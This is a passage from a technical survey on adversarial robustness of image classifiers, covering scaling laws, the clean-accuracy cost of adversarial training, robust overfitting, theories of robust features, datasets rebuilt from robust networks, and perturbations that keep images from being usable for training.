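Model size has helped mainly in combination with more data. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained four networks with a million generated images each. From smallest to largest, they reached 56.66%, 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%, so the last increase in size added little. With CIFAR-10 images alone, the 57.14% in the table is only 0.32 points above the same group's result with the somewhat smaller WideResNet-34-20.

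Bartoldson and colleagues increased both. Their best model trained on about 300 million different generated images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, with one real image for every seven generated ones. They also showed that the previous record holder had been too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With about the same amount, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older one with 267 million.

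### A predicted ceiling

To choose these sizes, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $E$, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The experiments covered eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights and datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. With good images, it is best to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate.

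The formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or an estimated 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The paper's record model needed about 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the trend by a factor of a billion, and a modest error in the exponents would greatly change the computation required. The prediction also assumes current training methods and architectures.

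The accuracy ceiling is more plausible than the compute estimate, because some independent evidence supports the ceiling. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record-holding model had misclassified, and on average they correctly identified about 64% of them. If people would also have recognised every image the model got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

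Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked pictures invalid because they no longer showed their original class clearly or seemed to show a different one. A perturbation of 8/255 can therefore change what a person sees in a 32-by-32 picture, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. Counting such pictures as errors makes the network look worse than it is. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

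## What else changes in a model trained on recomputed perturbations?

Adversarial training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary images, and training for too long lowers its robust accuracy as well. Adversarial training also changes the model's internal features, and perturbations computed from its gradients start to resemble parts of real images.

### Lost clean accuracy

In Mądry and colleagues' first CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) reports a similar drop, from 90.72% to 81.53%, in a wide network trained without random crops or flips. On Tiny ImageNet, their network's accuracy fell from 55.97% to 49.94%.

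The gap on CIFAR-10 has since narrowed. The record model of Bartoldson and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, but training it took about 300 million generated images. An ordinary network of the same size trained on the same data would probably exceed 95.2%, so robust training may reduce clean accuracy by more than this comparison suggests.

One explanation is that robustness and clean accuracy conflict in the data itself, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the two-class model of Tao and colleagues, for example, a robust learner has to give up the weak features, which lowers its clean accuracy. Unlimited data doesn't help, because the weak features are fragile no matter how precisely the learner measures them.

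It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. People recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, so a classifier can evidently be both accurate and fairly robust. The conflict between accuracy and robustness also depends on the attack's budget, since in the same model an attack with a budget below 0.01 could not reverse the weak features.

Another explanation is a shortage of data. In the linear model whose 3,072 coordinates each equal $0.02y$ plus noise, a budget of 0.01 is too small to reverse any coordinate, but the learner still has to estimate its weights from examples:

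| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 72% | 56% |
| Unlimited | 87% | 71% |

With 1,000 examples, the learner keeps about three fifths of its advantage over guessing on clean inputs, but only slightly more than a quarter under attack. The random errors in its weights mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can exploit all of them. Robustness therefore takes more examples than ordinary accuracy. The record model's 93.68% fits this explanation, though that model was also larger and better trained than the early ones.

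### Features that are hard to learn under attack

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, propose that adversarial training discourages a network from learning some useful features. They assume that each class has two features, which for cats might be ears and a tail. In their example, 60% of the pictures show both, 20% only ears, and 20% only a tail. The network learns one feature first, say the ears.

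In ordinary training, learning to detect tails as well corrects the errors on the tail-only pictures and does no harm elsewhere. Under attack, a newly learned tail detector is still fragile and gives the attacker another way to change the answer, even on pictures where the ears would have been enough. With the values that Zhou and Pei chose for illustration, their formulas give these average errors:

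| What the network has learned | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ears only | 20% | 58% |
| Ears, and tails with a fragile detector | 0% | 73% |
| Ears and tails, both equally sturdy | 0% | 46% |

The last row comes from making the tail detector as hard to attack as the ear detector. The network would benefit from learning both features, but its loss would first have to rise, and gradient descent tends to avoid that. The argument depends on the chosen values, and Zhou and Pei calculate errors before and after the feature appears instead of following a network through training.

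To remedy this, they start adversarial training from an ordinarily trained network and use that network's softened predictions on clean images as labels for the attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training gave 83.92% accuracy on clean images and 43.77% under AutoAttack. One version of their method reached 86.54% and 50.01%, and another, with a stronger penalty for changing the answer under attack, reached 83.45% and 51.87%. Even 86.54% is well below the roughly 94% clean accuracy that an ordinary ResNet-18 can reach.

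Network size also matters when an ordinary network supplies the labels. Zhou and Pei tested five existing methods that work this way. Four of the five improved both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on a WideResNet-34-10, but four made both worse on the smaller ResNet-18. A small network may not have enough capacity to match an ordinary network's predictions while resisting attack.

### Perturbations that point away from natural images

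Yi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Natural pictures occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and mathematicians model this part as a curved surface, or manifold. Part of a perturbation to a picture runs along this surface, towards other plausible pictures, and the rest points away from it. They argue that training on perturbations that point mostly away from the surface distorts the boundary between classes in places where the distortion doesn't help with real pictures.

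They estimate the surface by training a network that compresses each picture into a short code and rebuilds it, then varying one number in the code at a time and recording how the rebuilt picture changes. Perturbations made for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network lay at an average angle of 74° to the estimated surface, so they pointed mostly away from it.

The TART method trains on attacked images for the half of each mini-batch whose perturbations move furthest along the surface, and on clean images for the other half. Clean accuracy rose from 81.53% to 83.47% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.94% to 53.19% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed.

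Training on more clean images could raise clean accuracy by itself, whichever images the method picks. A simulation by Yi and colleagues helps separate this effect from the effect of which images are picked. They placed artificial data on a hemisphere, where they could calculate the surface exactly, and compared TART with a reversed version that attacked the opposite images but used the same share of clean data. With four classes in 100 dimensions and a budget of 0.03, TART reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. TART also did better in the other settings they tried.

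The theory behind the method is weaker evidence than this experiment. It bounds the difference between the errors on clean and perturbed data by four times the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the clean data lie exactly on a thin surface and the perturbed data lie off it, that distance is 1, its maximum, however small the perturbations are. The bound is then 4, which is uninformative because the errors can't differ by more than 1. The theory therefore doesn't show that large perturbations away from the surface do more harm than small ones.

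### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then falls, while the training loss keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Ordinary training of image networks is much less prone to it.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, both at the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy and at the end:

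| Dataset | Labels used in training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 47.35% | 41.42% | 82.67% | 84.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | Softened | 49.05% | 48.80% | 84.26% | 84.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 24.79% | 19.75% | 57.33% | 57.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softened | 26.36% | 26.24% | 58.80% | 59.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Original | 17.20% | 15.40% | 47.72% | 47.62% |
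| Tiny ImageNet | Softened | 18.29% | 18.39% | 47.46% | 47.56% |

The simplest remedy is to stop at the best checkpoint, and Rice and colleagues found that several standard ways of reducing overfitting did no better. But clean accuracy may still be rising at that point. With the original labels on CIFAR-10, stopping early results in robust accuracy 5.93 points higher and clean accuracy 2.24 points lower than continuing to train.

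Training for much longer can also restore robust accuracy. In a large enough network, Dong and colleagues saw robust test error fall, rise, and then fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and the rise, and a small one improved throughout. Researchers had seen the same "double descent" in ordinary training, mostly when many training labels were wrong.

### Does a perturbed image still deserve its label?

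That resemblance led Dong and colleagues to suspect the labels. Suppose every viewer calls a picture a cat, but after the perturbation one in ten would call it a dog. Adversarial training still labels it "cat" with complete certainty. If every picture changes this much, Dong and colleagues treat the mismatch as equivalent to having at least 10% of the labels wrong.

For an idealised attack, they prove a lower bound on this label noise:

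$$\text{noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \text{sampling error}$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that a clean image truly belongs to its labeled class, $L$ limits how fast that probability changes as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are bounds on its curvature. For small budgets, the bound grows with ε, and it is zero if every clean image is unambiguous. For large budgets, the negative term dominates, so the formula doesn't prove that noise keeps growing, although Dong and colleagues interpret the bound as roughly proportional to the budget.

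Their experiments agree with these predictions. Robust overfitting disappeared when they used small budgets or trained only on the images that several models classified most confidently. They also perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way. With a budget of 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Random noise with a radius of 80/255 produced no such overfitting, so unusual inputs alone aren't enough to cause it.

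The comparison with wrong labels is imperfect, because no cat picture in their example is labelled "dog". The training set simply contains no sign that some pictures are ambiguous, which may make the learner too certain. Also, perturbations of 8/255 may change what people see in only a few pictures. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found made up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and they had attacked a much more robust network.

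To soften the labels, Dong and colleagues first train a robust network in the usual way and then use its predictions on attacked images to train a second one:

$$\text{new label} = \lambda \cdot \text{prediction at temperature } T + (1-\lambda)\cdot \text{original label}$$

The temperature $T$ divides the class scores, so a value above 1 makes the prediction less certain. If the prediction for a cat image is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% frog, and λ is 0.8, the new label is 68% cat, 24% dog and 8% frog. The method sets $T$ and λ automatically by testing which values best predict the labels of attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 1.47 and 0.8. Robust accuracy then fell by 0.25 points after its peak, instead of 5.93, but the method requires training two robust networks. With an earlier method that used fixed values of 2 and 0.5, it fell by 2.43 points.

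These results don't establish why softer labels help. Dong and colleagues take their labels from predictions on the attacked image, arguing that the original label no longer fits it. Zhou and Pei instead use an ordinary network's prediction on the clean image, arguing that the attacked image should get the same answer. Both methods raise robust accuracy, even though their justifications conflict. Zhou and Pei attribute the success of Dong and colleagues' method to easier learning and to combining what two networks have learned.

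### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose that a model already learns most of each robust feature in ordinary training, but with a small amount of all the others mixed in. Adversarial training, in their account, removes this mixture and leaves the rest of the feature nearly unchanged.

They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data of the form

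$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ orthogonal features, $z$ gives the strength of each, and ξ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ features appear in each input, and the label depends on a weighted sum of $z$. Images seem to fit this description to some degree. Allen-Zhu and Li reconstructed CIFAR-10 images from the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network, using on average no more than about 4% of the features per image.

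After ordinary training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

$$w \approx \underbrace{M_j}_{\text{one feature}} + \underbrace{\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j} \pm M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

The mixture appears because each training step moves the weights in a direction that correlates with the label, and every feature correlates with the label a little. With $d$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 28, each unwanted feature has a weight of about 0.003. A clean input contains few of these features, with different signs, so together they typically change the neuron's response by about 0.003. But an attacker can change all 10,000 features slightly at once. Such a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 0.2 (a fifth of the signal's typical length), shifts the response by about 0.055, roughly 20 times as much.

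Ordinary training does little to remove the mixture, because the mixture barely affects the network's output on clean inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network stays almost completely vulnerable even with unlimited data and very long training. The harmful direction depends on the data, not on the network's random starting weights, which would explain why the same perturbation can fool separately trained networks.

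If adversarial training then continues from this network, it reaches near-perfect accuracy against every perturbation within a suitable ℓ2 budget, even with a single-step attack. The total change to the weights is small relative to their size. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights also pointed in similar directions before and after adversarial training, but in very different directions from their random starting values.

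The robust network relies on thresholds. An attacker has to spread a small perturbation thinly over many features, so a neuron that ignores weak responses doesn't react to it. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so it remains vulnerable to perturbations of length around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 in this example. Ignoring constant factors, the network can withstand perturbations approaching $1/\sqrt{k}$, or about 0.19. This is another reason adversarial training needs more complex models.

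### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) presents a theory in which ordinary training learns mostly non-robust features and barely learns the robust ones, and adversarial training reverses this.

They divide each input into patches, as if cutting up a photograph. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a faint texture. The learner is again a network with one hidden layer, which applies the same filters to every patch. Early in training, its weight $A$ on the robust feature and its weight $B$ on the non-robust one grow roughly as follows:

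$$A \leftarrow A + c\,A^2\sum \alpha^3, \qquad B \leftarrow B + c\,B^2\sum \beta^3$$

The sums run over the patches, α and β are the strengths of the features in them, and $c$ is a small constant. In one simulation, each input had one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums are then 8 and 15, so the weaker feature has the larger sum because it appears in more patches. A weight also grows faster as it gets larger. If both weights start at 0.1, the formula gives an $A$ of only about 0.21 by the time $B$ is growing rapidly. The network then fits its training data using $B$, the loss gets close to zero, and $A$ stops growing.

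Under adversarial training, the attack gets stronger as the network relies more on a feature. The simulation used a budget of 1.2, enough to cancel a feature of strength 1 completely, so $B$ eventually stops growing. The attack can reduce the robust feature's strength from 2 to 0.8, which is 40% of the original. The formula cubes this fraction, so the growth of $A$ can slow to about 6% of its normal rate but never stops. In the simulation, the network first learned mainly the non-robust feature, and its robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150. Robust accuracy then rose as the robust feature began to catch up.

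Li and Li also tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They rebuilt the images from the features of either an ordinary network (the non-robust set) or a robust one (the robust set), then tracked how well a learner classified each set during training. Ordinary training favoured the non-robust set, and adversarial training improved performance on the robust set. Crawford and colleagues found that images rebuilt from a robust network still contain some non-robust patterns, which would weaken this evidence.

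The two theories disagree about how much of the robust features an ordinary network has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that it has already learned most of each one, while Li and Li argue that it has hardly learned them. The experiments behind the two theories could both be right, because they use different measurements and a small change in weights can have a large effect on a network's outputs. The theories also start adversarial training from different points, with Allen-Zhu and Li using an ordinary network and Li and Li using random weights.

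Neither theory explains the loss of clean accuracy, because in both, adversarial training produces a network that is almost perfectly accurate with or without an attack. Zhou and Pei try to explain the loss by combining purification with features that appear in only some pictures. Both proofs also cover only shallow networks, and Li and Li use a single-step attack instead of PGD.

### Readable perturbations and other tasks

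Perturbations made for an ordinary network look like noise. When Allen-Zhu and Li attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-34, the perturbations looked more like parts of actual CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial training also changed their pictures of features in deeper layers, from a car mixed with other patterns to a cleaner car.

A linear model shows why this happens, because the gradient of its score with respect to the input is its list of weights. In the model of Tao and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's gradient includes 40,000 weak features, which would look like noise if they were pixels. The robust classifier gives these features no weight, so its gradient contains only the strong feature, and an attacker has to change something that really distinguishes the classes to fool it.

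Such features may also be more useful outside the task they came from. Li and colleagues found that robust features stayed useful across four kinds of training much better than non-robust features did, but all four used the same images, so this is only indirect evidence about new tasks. A task that depends on fine texture could suffer, because adversarial training may have removed the patterns it needs.

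### Other attacks and uneven losses

Robustness to one kind of perturbation can come at the expense of robustness to another. The model of Tao and colleagues gives a simple example:

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 84.1% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 | 9% | 83.6% |
| ℓ2 budget of 1 | 89% | 50% |

The adversarially trained classifier relies entirely on one strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker can change that feature by only 0.02, but an ℓ2 attacker can use its whole budget on it. The ordinary classifier withstands the ℓ2 attack better because it spreads its weight over many features.

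Deep networks don't have to follow this pattern, and adversarial training can help against changes absent from training, such as the blur and noise that Mouton and colleagues added to medical images.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Suppose cats and dogs differ only in 40,000 weak features, while ships and trucks differ in one strong feature. Ordinary training gives 97.7% accuracy on cats and dogs and 84.1% on ships and trucks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, adversarial training leaves ships and trucks at 84.1% but lowers cats and dogs, previously the easier pair, to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The average falls from about 91% to 67%.

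## Can a fixed dataset make an ordinarily trained model robust?

A fixed dataset can make an ordinarily trained network somewhat robust to very small perturbations, but at the common budget of 8/255 the datasets tested here give almost no robustness. The best-known such dataset consists of images rebuilt from the internal features of an adversarially trained network, so building it requires adversarial training first.

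### Stored points and the space around them

Mądry and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two classes of points on a plane, where an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. A straight line easily separates the points but cuts through some of the squares, so the attacker can move those points across the line. Storing a perturbed copy of each point adds only one more point to each square. For a CIFAR-10 image, the equivalent of the square is a box with about 10⁹²⁵ corners, and the attacker picks a new point in it after seeing the trained model.

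Stored perturbations can still work in principle if they make the fragile features useless. Take the two-class model of Tao and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 40,000 weak ones that average 0.01 times the label. Suppose a dataset mixes clean inputs with inputs whose weak features have moved by 0.02 against the label, and the learner sets each weight to the average of the label times the input. A new attack with a budget of 0.02 then leaves these accuracies:

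| Share of clean inputs | Accuracy under a new attack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 40% | 9% |

In an even mix of clean and perturbed inputs, the weak features average to zero, so the learner ignores them and becomes as robust as adversarial training would make it. With slightly too many perturbed inputs, it learns the reversed features and becomes vulnerable again. Features in photographs differ in strength, so no single mix would balance them all. Adversarial training doesn't need the right mix in advance, because it recomputes the attack whenever the weights change.

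### Perturbations borrowed from other models

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) trained networks partly on perturbations made for other networks that had already been trained. The aim was to fix a fault in single-step adversarial training, where a network can lower its loss by making the attack produce weak perturbations.

They found this fault in an Inception v3 model that two of the team had earlier helped to train on single-step examples from ImageNet. With a budget of 16/256, the model's accuracy was 73.4% under a single-step attack, 41.7% under an attack with two gradient steps, and 35.2% when the single-step attack took a small random step before computing the gradient. A random first step therefore helped the attack more than a first step along the gradient at the original image.

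The model being trained can't weaken perturbations computed on a separate network with frozen weights. Ensemble adversarial training perturbs half of each mini-batch with a single-step attack that alternates between using the model being trained and several frozen networks. The frozen networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set, which makes much of the method equivalent to training on stored perturbations.

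To test the results, Tramèr and colleagues transferred 20 attacks from networks that had played no part in training. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with the same budget of 16/256:

| Network and source of perturbations | Clean | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
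| Inception v3, itself and two others | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three others | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, none | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two others | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Training on perturbations computed on other networks clearly helps against transferred attacks. Using three other networks instead of two made almost no difference, so Tramèr and colleagues attribute the benefit more to generating the perturbations independently of the model being trained than to their variety.

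The Inception ResNet v2 also came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. After its release, most of the final entries built on it. Average accuracy concealed large differences in worst-case accuracy, though. The overall winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks, while the accuracy of another entry, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to the released network, never fell below 53.6%.

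Mądry and colleagues object that this is not an effective defence against an attacker who has the network's weights, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks. Tramèr and colleagues concede the point. Under multi-step attacks computed on the network itself, their networks did about as badly as a network trained only on its own single-step examples. They reply that an attacker without the weights has to transfer perturbations from another network, and multi-step perturbations transferred poorly in their tests. But an attacker without the weights could still estimate the gradient if they can query the network and see its confidence scores.

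Similarly, their theoretical guarantee bounds the error under a new transferred attack only if that attack is, on average, not much stronger than those used in training.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues instead tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. They wanted a dataset in which the features used by a robust network predict the label as well as before and all other features are unrelated to it. Ordinary training would then have only robust features to learn.

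They can't edit features directly, so they search for a new image $x_r$ that produces the same internal description as the original $x$:

$$\min_{x_r}\; \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $g$ is an adversarially trained network without its last layer, so $g(x)$ is the list of features from which that network computes its class scores. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

```
train a robust network by adversarial training, and let g be all but its last layer
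for each training image x with label y:
    z ← another training image, picked at random
    repeat 1,000 times:
        move z by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the distance between g(z) and g(x)
        clip z to valid pixel values
    save z with label y
train a new network on the saved images in the ordinary way
```

The method uses the same kind of gradient steps as an ℓ2 attack but has no perturbation budget, so the result can be far from its starting image. The starting image is random so that anything left over from it has no relation to the label $y$. The method assumes that the gradient steps don't change features outside $g$, which nobody can enforce.

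As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with the features of an ordinary network. They also tried starting from random noise, with ten times as many steps. These are the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 budget of 0.25 | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
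| The same, starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from ordinary features (control) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| The same, starting from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the rebuilding procedure alone doesn't create robustness. The control images still looked more like the images they started from than the ones they were meant to match, yet a model trained on them classified clean images well.

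Ilyas and colleagues found the same pattern when the learner's architecture differed from that of the network that supplied the features, so the dataset doesn't simply encode one network's weights. They also attacked the robust learner with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner loss, trying several step sizes, and its accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points.

The learner is still much less robust than the adversarially trained network, partly because it was trained on rebuilt images and tested on ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, its robust accuracy was 77.33% on its training images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. So it lost about 15 points on unfamiliar images and another 14 because ordinary images differ from rebuilt ones.

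### When the gradient disappears

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, rebuilt CIFAR-10 from a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and trained four kinds of network on the result. They then compared 20-step PGD with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255:

| Learner | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% | 26.18% |
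| AlexNet | 51.62% | 25.64% | 0.02% | 18.95% |
| VGG11 | 61.59% | 34.64% | 0.40% | 24.09% |
| ResNet20 | 66.29% | 7.35% | 0.00% | 35.35% |

PGD failed because the models trained on the fixed dataset had become extremely confident. During training, their loss and its gradient shrank towards zero on images they classified correctly and grew on images they misclassified. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowered the loss on both groups. The networks were standard, without the rounding or randomness that makes the gradient unreliable in some other defences, and only the training images had changed.

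Tsilivis and colleagues had the same problem with their own method, adv-KIP, which optimises the dataset directly. Where adversarial training searches for the best weights, adv-KIP searches for the best training set $D$:

$$\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_D(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_D$ is the model that results from training on $D$. Since this search is intractable for a deep network, they replace the network with kernel regression, whose predictions have an exact formula:

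$$f_D(x) = K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the images and labels in $D$, and $K$ measures how similar two images are. With a suitable choice of $K$, the formula describes the training of an infinitely wide neural network. The program repeatedly draws ordinary images, attacks them with PGD against the current $f_D$, and adjusts $X$ and $Y$ to lower the loss on the attacked images.

On MNIST, a kernel model trained on 5,000 optimised images reached 96.31% clean accuracy and 76.62% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. Small neural networks trained on optimised images were accurate under PGD but not under AutoAttack. One trained on another optimised MNIST set fell from 97.17% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack, while an adversarially trained network fell only from 95.82% to 88.77%. The corresponding small network for CIFAR-10 fell from 67.03% to 0.00%.

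The timing is also consistent with false robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under PGD started to rise only after about 250 epochs, by which time its training loss had reached zero. Further training could then do little except make the network more confident.

### Smaller budgets

The original result used much smaller perturbations, so the failures at 8/255 don't refute it. A full 8/255 perturbation has an ℓ2 norm about seven times the budget of 0.25. Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on the dataset that Ilyas and colleagues published and report similar failures under ℓ2 attacks, but they didn't use random crops or flips. Li and colleagues found that the choice of augmentation greatly affects networks trained on such datasets.

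With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Li and colleagues measured 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had found with weaker attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, one of their learners scored 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack. The two scores are close, so the learner's gradient was still mostly informative, and its remaining robustness, though small, was probably real. Robustness depended heavily on the kind of training. When Li and colleagues applied their four kinds of training to images rebuilt from a robust supervised network, the worst kept only 0.23% accuracy at 4/255.

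Crawford and colleagues repeated the rebuilding experiment in 2026 with ResNet-50s and tested them with 100 steps of targeted PGD:

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Ordinary training on rebuilt images | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 94.1% | 84.5% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

Under the same attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network scored 61.6% and the ordinarily trained one scored 2.0%. The paper describes this difference as a drop, but the ordinarily trained network never had the other network's robustness. The control network, trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network, also scored 2.0%.

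Robustness can therefore be partly a property of the data. At 3/255, changing only the training images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%, nearly half the gain from adversarial training. At 5/255, the share fell to about a ninth. AutoAttack might lower the 42.2% figure somewhat.

### Why fragile features return

Li and colleagues suggest that cleaning the data can't be enough because the model itself is a second source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found that attacks on a learner trained on rebuilt images also affected other networks trained the same way, which suggests that these weaknesses aren't just quirks of individual networks. At 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks counted as quirks by their measure, and most of the others changed features that the comparison networks shared.

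They then rebuilt the images a second time, using the features of the learner trained on the first set. The new images looked much like their random starting pictures, as in the control with an ordinary network. The learner apparently relied on fragile features, even though its training images came from a robust network.

Crawford and colleagues attribute this to the entanglement that Springer's group described. An image that contains a robust picture of an ear also contains the faint textures that make up the ear, and ordinary training can use those textures instead. The rebuilding steps may also add faint patterns that happen to predict the label, since nothing holds the features outside $g$ fixed. In either case, the dataset limits which features are available, but ordinary training doesn't favor the ones that withstand an attack.

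## Can perturbed images keep data from being used for training?

Perturbed images can stop an ordinarily trained model from learning much, as long as the model has few clean images of the same classes and nobody processes the perturbed ones before training. Heavy JPEG compression or adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy, and owners can't strengthen the protection once their images are online.

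People who post family photographs, artists who show work online, and social media companies guarding their data from competitors might all want to keep their images from being used for training. To do this, they perturb each image before publishing it. The image looks the same to people, but a model trained on such images should do badly on unperturbed ones. Huang and colleagues called these images "unlearnable examples", and the name now covers images made by many methods.

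### Lowering the loss instead of raising it

Fowl and colleagues perturb images to raise a crafting model's loss. Huang and colleagues instead lower the loss with "error-minimizing" noise, which makes each image easier to classify correctly.

This can prevent learning because an image changes the weights less when the network already classifies it confidently. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label. The derivative is −0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and −0.01 at 0.99, so an image at 0.99 pushes that score up a fiftieth as strongly as one at 0.5. If the noise alone is enough to reach 0.99, also learning about whiskers reduces the loss very little.

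The objective contains two minimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \text{average of } \min_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The program alternates between them:

```
start with a network with random weights θ
repeat until the network classifies nearly all perturbed images correctly:
    train θ on a few mini-batches of perturbed images
    for each image x with label y:
        δ ← result of several PGD steps that lower L(θ, x + δ, y), within the budget
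save the perturbed images with their original labels
```

The alternation seems to matter. A learner trained on the helpful perturbations that Tao and colleagues made for a frozen network reached 61.35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas alternation usually keeps clean accuracy between 20% and 27%. A fully trained network already recognises most of the pictures, so noise made for it can simply strengthen the features already in them. A network that has trained on only a few mini-batches recognises little, so the noise itself probably has to indicate the class.

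Fowl and colleagues measured 19.85% accuracy with loss-lowering noise and 6.25% with their own perturbations, but later measurements are closer together. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports 24.82% and 19.11%, respectively, and *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reports 26.52% and 29.85%, which reverses the order. Both methods greatly damage ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but which one does more damage depends on the setup.

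The two methods also suit different data owners. Liu and colleagues report that making loss-lowering noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 28 minutes, while the loss-raising attack takes about 11 hours. But the alternating method used to make loss-lowering noise needs the whole dataset at once, so the loss-raising attack is more convenient for a website that receives new photographs every minute.

### A shortcut made with a linear model

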